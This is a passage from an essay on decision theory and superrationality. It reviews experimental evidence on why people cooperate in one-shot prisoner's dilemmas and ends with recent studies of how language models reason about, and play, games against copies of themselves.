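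A large universe does not help her estimate how much more strongly her choices correlate with those of agents who share her values than with those of other agents. She has little evidence about this difference, and when the gains are modest, whether she should help at all depends on it.

Treutlein raises the further difficulty that Mara has to predict what a somewhat different mind would do in a somewhat different situation, while that mind is trying to predict what she would do. She can't settle her beliefs about the other mind before choosing, because how she would respond to it affects what she should believe. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this was connected with some of his reasons for doubting that the argument has practical implications for humans. If the number of agents is infinite, the losses and gains may both be infinite. Treutlein assumes a finite number, and Oesterheld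 expects most of his conclusions to hold in an infinite universe, but neither offers a theory that would establish this.

Mara also doesn't know what distant agents want. Oesterheld replies that she doesn't know how common her own values are either. Since people on Earth disagree about what matters, she has no reason to assume that hers are the most widespread. She could favour things that many value systems are likely to endorse, or leave the question to better-informed successors, including future AI systems.

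This reply gives her a reason to consider other values, but she still knows much better how to serve her own. If her attempts to help succeed only 40% of the time, a benefit of 2 is worth 0.8 on average, which is less than what she gives up. A benefit of 100 would still be worth trying for. Her uncertainty rules out small trades more easily than large ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on the subject up to 2025 but says the subject is not currently one of the institute's research priorities.

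### Reasoners who count only effects

A causal decision theorist will not help, because helping reduces the payoff to her own values by 1 and has no effect on distant agents. Oesterheld suggests that she might accept a weaker version of the argument if the many-worlds interpretation is correct. Her future selves would then split into many branches, and she could cause them all to cooperate by committing now. This gives her no reason to cooperate with agents who already exist elsewhere.

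Treutlein mentions another reply, for people who are unsure which decision theory is right. In the illustration with a million agents, helping is worth 99 by the evidential calculation and −1 by the causal one. If Mara weights the two figures by her confidence in each theory, she should help once she gives the evidential theory more than a 1% chance of being right. With more agents, an even smaller chance would be enough. But this reply assumes that she can average values across the theories, and it has her act on a theory she considers almost certainly false simply because the stakes are higher under that theory.

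Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with a twin, but it may not support the argument either, because a 1% correlation between strangers need not mean they run the same procedure. A reader made a similar point about Christiano's analysis, and Christiano replied that he had in mind an updateless version of evidential decision theory.

Being updateless matters because agents may learn something that makes the compromise bad for them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player gets two points from a strawberry cake and one from a vanilla cake, and another player has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each will control a machine that makes only one flavour, and each can take one cake or send the other player 1.2 cakes. If the flavours are equally likely, both benefit from agreeing today to give all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour. Each can then expect 2.2 points, compared with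 1.5 if they both keep their own cake. But if the flavour turns out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under the plan, instead of one cake. An evidential decision theorist who takes this news into account no longer has a reason to follow the plan. Treutlein avoids the problem by assuming that agents can commit themselves to a compromise, or will never learn enough to want to leave it.

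## What people and language models do in these games

People often cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, although few of them have heard of superrationality or evidential decision theory. *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) collects results from several experiments. Rapoport found in 1988 that half his subjects cooperated. Khadjavi and Lange found that 37% of the students they tested cooperated, compared with 56% of the prison inmates. On the British television show Golden Balls, contestants cooperated 55% of the time when more than £500 was at stake and 74% of the time when less was.

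These rates don't show why people cooperate. A cooperator may be kind, be confused, or expect the other player to choose as she does. Zhong and colleagues found that cooperation rose from about 50% to as much as 60% when the experimenter gave the game a friendly name, such as "cooperative game". The name doesn't change the payoffs, but it could change what players want, what they expect of each other, or both. Experimenters learn more about why people cooperate by changing what a player knows about the other player's move.

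### When the other player's move is known

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). The same people played three versions of the game. In one they didn't know what the other player had done, in another they knew the other player had cooperated, and in the third they knew the other player had defected. The figures below come from *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), the published version of Dhami and al-Nowaihi's paper, which lists four later studies that replicated and extended the results.

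| What the player knew | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 63% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% | 84% |
| The other had defected | 3% | 97% |

The first row is surprising because the other player must have either cooperated or defected, and few people cooperated once they knew which. The three rows describe the same players, so people who were willing to cooperate after learning the other player's move can account for at most 19 of the 37 percentage points. In at least 18% of cases, therefore, a player cooperated when she didn't know the other player's move but defected when she learned it, whichever move it was.

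This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would do something whether you learned that an event had happened or that it hadn't, you should also do it without knowing. A causal decision theorist follows the principle here and defects whether or not she knows the other player's move. An evidential decision theorist may cooperate while her choice is still evidence about that move, but she defects once she knows it. Many of the players chose as though cooperating would make the other player more likely to cooperate, and stopped cooperating once they knew the other player's move.

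Shafir and Tversky called the behaviour quasi-magical thinking, and did not conclude that people believe they have this influence. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains that magical thinking is the mistaken belief that an act affects something it can't affect, while a quasi-magical thinker acts as if she believed this without explicitly believing it.

Shafir and Tversky also had a more general explanation, that people who face uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. A player who asked herself what she would do if the other player cooperated, and what she would do if the other player defected, would see that she would defect in both cases, but many players don't ask themselves this. They interpreted some answers to Newcomb's problem in the same way, along with mistakes in Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The puzzle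 has no second player, so those mistakes can't come from treating one's own choice as evidence of someone else's.

The two explanations differ on whether the opponent should matter. If people simply fail to think ahead, they should do so against any opponent, but if they treat their own choice as evidence, they should do so only with opponents who seem to be like them. According to *Evidential Equilibria*, Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger (2005) found signs of evidential reasoning when people dealt with other humans but not with something non-human. Krueger (2008) adds that most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but are relatively unsure how outsiders will act.

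This favours the evidential explanation, though not decisively, because people may also be kinder to humans than to machines, and to their own group than to others. A better test would vary both the opponent and what the player knows about the opponent's choice. Players who cooperate out of kindness should continue to do so after learning that a fellow human has already cooperated, while those who cooperate for evidential reasons should stop.

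### Cold water and the voter's illusion

Tversky had already looked for the same habit outside games. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In the first of two experiments, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then held it in the water again. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, the students heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with more illness and an earlier death. Half of them also heard that exercise makes people with the healthier type more tolerant of cold, and the other half heard that it makes them less tolerant. On the second try, most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart.

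Keeping an arm in cold water does not change the heart, so this experiment resembles the smoking lesion problem. The students still acted on the correlation, and some endured extra pain. If people respond this way to a symptom, their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence that they have grasped Hofstadter's argument or Drescher's. Both arguments depend on distinguishing a symptom from shared reasoning, and the students did not act on that distinction.

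The second experiment was about voting. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so it is hard to explain why people who care only about the result vote. Respondents imagined that they supported Party A in a country where each of two parties had 4 million supporters and another 4 million voters were independent. Some read that the supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the better turnout would win. The second group was more willing to vote and more inclined to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

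One extra vote is very unlikely to matter in either story. But in the second story, a respondent may have a reason to vote if she takes her own vote as a sign of what similar people will do. If her voting is evidence that each of Party A's supporters is 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote, she can expect about 4,000 more votes for her side. She also has to believe that her decision is weaker evidence about Party B's supporters, because if it is equally good evidence about them, they gain 4,000 votes too. The same condition limited cooperation with distant agents, which depended more on the difference between two correlations than on the size of either.

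Wikisum objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one. In surveys from real elections, people often overestimate support for their own side, as in these figures from *Evidential Equilibria*.

| US presidential election | Democratic voters who expected their candidate to win | Republican voters who expected theirs to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 78% | 84% |
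| 1964 | 99% | 31% |
| 1984 | 29% | almost 100% |
| 1988 | 52% | 94% |

In 1960, large majorities on both sides expected to win. But in the landslides of 1964 and 1984, most of the losing side's voters expected to lose, so public information can outweigh this tendency. The figures also have other explanations, since people may expect what they hope for or judge the country by their friends. The survey also compares supporters of different parties, whereas the voter's illusion concerns what a person infers from her decision to *vote*.

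*If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us* reports two field studies in which voters overestimated their party's support among people who don't vote. In the second study, they did so even when shown poll-based forecasts. The more committed they were to voting for the party, the larger the error. Reasonable use of one's own choice as evidence can't fully explain this, since one voter's preference should add almost nothing to a poll. These results come somewhat closer to showing that people vote *because* of what their vote indicates about others, but they don't establish it.

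### Evidential equilibrium

Dhami and al-Nowaihi built a formal model of people who reason like this. Each player has a *social projection function*, which maps each strategy she might choose to the strategies she expects from the others. She is a causal reasoner if she expects the same from them whatever she chooses, and an evidential reasoner if her expectations can vary with her choice. In an *evidential equilibrium*, every player chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff according to her own projection function. The players' expectations may be wrong, but if they are all correct, the equilibrium is called *consistent*.

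Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate with whatever probability x she chooses for herself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she expects

1 + 3x − x²

This is the formula for Hofstadter's players with their separate dice. Its value is highest when x is 1, so Row cooperates. The result then depends on Column.

- If he projects in the same way, he cooperates too. Both players' expectations are correct, and the equilibrium is consistent.
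- If he is a causal reasoner, he defects and Row gets nothing. This is still an evidential equilibrium, because each has done what seemed best, but it isn't consistent.

If both players are causal reasoners and each correctly expects the other to defect, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Dhami and al-Nowaihi think a mixture of causal and evidential reasoners best explains why some people cooperate and others don't.

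The players in *Evidential Equilibria* resemble Spohn's, but Spohn's share a single joint distribution. Spohn also defends his players' choices as rational, while *Evidential Equilibria* treats evidential reasoning as a heuristic or bias. It argues that the reasoning can't be valid, because if defecting is best whether the other player cooperates or defects, it follows logically that defecting is best. This is the dominance argument, and it assumes that the players' choices are independent, which evidential decision theorists dispute.

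A better reason to call evidential reasoning a heuristic is that people seem to use it automatically. Krueger's survey of the evidence reports that people aren't aware of reasoning this way, that a distracting task doesn't impede it, and that stopping takes considerable effort. Someone who had worked through an argument like Hofstadter's would know she had done so, and only a few of his twenty friends came close to that argument.

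The model's main weakness is that it can fit almost any result. Suppose two players each demand a share of a cake, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that any division of the whole cake that gives both players something is a consistent evidential equilibrium for some choice of projection functions. In the prisoner's dilemma, one can match any rate of cooperation by adjusting the proportions of evidential and causal reasoners. The only real tests of the model are therefore predictions that hold whatever the proportions, such as the prediction that cooperation falls when players learn that the other player has cooperated.

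### How strongly people expect a match

Requiring that players expect an exact match, as Row does above, removes most of this freedom. But it also implies that a cooperator is certain the other player will cooperate, and real cooperators are much less confident. According to Krueger, they put the probability at 60% to 70%, and defectors are about as confident that others will defect.

That is too low for evidential reasoning alone to explain their choices, at least with the payoffs used here. If Row thinks there is a 65% chance that Column will match her either way, cooperating is worth 1.95 to her and defecting 2.4, because 65% is below the usual threshold of 5/7, or about 71%. The example in *Evidential Equilibria* has payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, and the same threshold. With Drescher's payoffs, 65% would be more than enough. So in the usual game, either some cooperators are much more confident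 than average, or they have another reason to cooperate.

Expectations of this strength need not be irrational. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a board that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of their peers would agree too, while those who refused thought that 76.7% would refuse. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that the two figures can't both be right, since they add up to more than 100%, but they come from people with different evidence. Someone who considers every possible rate of agreement equally likely should raise her estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 after observing one person agree, even if that person is herself. The students' estimates aren't far from 2/3.

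A link between people's choices and their expectations could also arise because cooperators expected cooperation from the start and chose to return it. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* found that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate, independently of concerns about reputation and self-image, but this doesn't show whether the choice or the expectation comes first.

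The hawk-dove game helps to separate the possibilities. Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1. If players formed their expectations first and then selfishly chose the best reply, those who thought the other player was more than 50% likely to be a dove would choose hawk. Rubinstein and Salant found instead that the more likely players were to choose dove, the more likely they thought the other player was to choose it. This rules out selfish best replies as the source of the pattern, which could still come from projection or from a wish to treat doves kindly.

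### Kindness, confusion and visible guilt

Kindness explains part of the results in the prisoner's dilemma. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 16% of players cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 3% did when they knew the other had defected, although a selfish player would defect in both cases. But kindness doesn't easily explain why 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice.

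In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory, people dislike unequal outcomes, so Row loses β for every point by which she ends up ahead of Column. With the usual payoffs, if she knows that he has cooperated, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so she should cooperate if β is above 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt later estimated that β is 0.6 for about 40% of people and zero for the rest. Their theory therefore predicts that about 40% of players will cooperate with a known cooperator.

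In another theory, due to Russell Cooper and colleagues, people get a warm glow from cooperating. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 8, 4 and 0, and a player's glow is worth 3 points. If the other player cooperates, she gets 11 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. She will therefore cooperate if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to. Learning that he has cooperated should make her more willing to cooperate, but it made Shafir and Tversky's players much less willing.

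All theories that change only what players want share this problem. If Row would rather defect whichever move she learned the other player had made, then defecting is better in both cases by her own values. It must also be better on average, provided the probabilities of the two cases don't depend on her choice. However kind or prone to guilt she is, she will cooperate without knowing the other player's move only if those probabilities vary with her choice or she fails to think the cases through. In *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"*, Daley and Sadowski (2016) reach a related result, showing that their model of magical thinking is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, inequity aversion and reciprocity in prisoner's dilemmas.

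People may cooperate partly out of kindness and partly because their own choice is evidence of what the other player will do. In Christiano's wormhole game, a player should cooperate if her kindness and the correlation between the players' choices add up to slightly more than a half. The expectations that Krueger reports imply a correlation of about 0.3, the gap between 65% and 35%. Someone who cares about the other player a quarter as much as about herself would then have just enough reason to cooperate. Once she learns the other's move, the correlation disappears, and that much kindness isn't enough by itself. This mixture would produce Shafir and Tversky's pattern without anyone being very kind or very confident of a match.

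People make many mistakes in these games, so some of the cooperation in any experiment is probably due to confusion. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer and told them its strategy, which was to cooperate until they first defected and then never cooperate again. The players had no other person to be kind to and didn't have to guess their opponent's strategy, but only 1% to 3% of them always chose as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time.

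However, working out the best response over many rounds is harder than choosing once, and simple misunderstanding doesn't fit the one-shot results well. A player who had misread the payoff table should cooperate about as often whether or not she knows the other player's move. But only 3% cooperated with a known defector, so nearly everyone seems to have understood the payoffs in that case. The remaining plausible kind of confusion is the one Shafir and Tversky proposed, which arises only when the other player's move is unknown.

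Capraro and Halpern (2016) offer an explanation based on prediction. A player who decides to defect may worry that the other player will sense her guilt. Suppose Column will cooperate unless he notices that Row is about to defect, and she thinks he would notice with probability t. She gets 3 by cooperating and can expect 5 − 4t by defecting, so she should cooperate if t is more than 1/2. If she already knows what he did, he can no longer react to her choice, and she should defect. This again matches Shafir and Tversky's pattern.

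Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that players in a typical experiment are anonymous and connected only by computer, so they can't read each other's faces. People might still bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. One could test this by separately varying whether players can see each other and how alike they believe they are. Fear of being found out should depend mainly on visibility, and evidential reasoning on perceived similarity.

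### Asking language models and watching them play

Researchers have begun to put similar questions to language models, whose copies are much more alike than any two people. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, including games against similar players. Decision theorists agree on the answers to some of these questions and disagree on others. Answers to the disputed questions varied considerably between the models available at the time, but models that did better on the agreed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory.

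A model's opinion about which choice is rational may not predict its play. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. They told each model either that the other players were AI agents or that it was playing against itself. The description significantly changed how much the models cooperated. But a model could also respond to the others' earlier moves, so the result doesn't isolate reasoning about a copy's choice the way a one-shot dilemma would.

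Prompts and training data make such results hard to interpret. A model trained on the internet's many discussions of Newcomb's problem can repeat a familiar argument for taking one box without applying it in an unfamiliar game. A model told "you are playing against yourself" might also cooperate because the sentence sounds friendly, just as calling a game "cooperative" can lead people to cooperate. An experimenter could change the story and the payoffs while keeping the structure, and check whether the model stops cooperating when the correlation becomes too weak to justify it. Shafir and Tversky's comparison would also help. A model that cooperates with a copy only because the prompt sounds friendly should still cooperate after learning that the copy has cooperated, whereas an evidential reasoner should defect.

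Copies of a language model are also not quite twins in Nozick's sense, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. If each independently cooperates 70% of the time, they will match in only 58% of games. The copies share that probability but draw from it separately, as Hofstadter's players did with dice. A copy that already knew the probability would learn nothing about the other's move from its own, so by the evidential formula it should defect. A functional decision theorist would instead look for the best shared probability, which is still 100% with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
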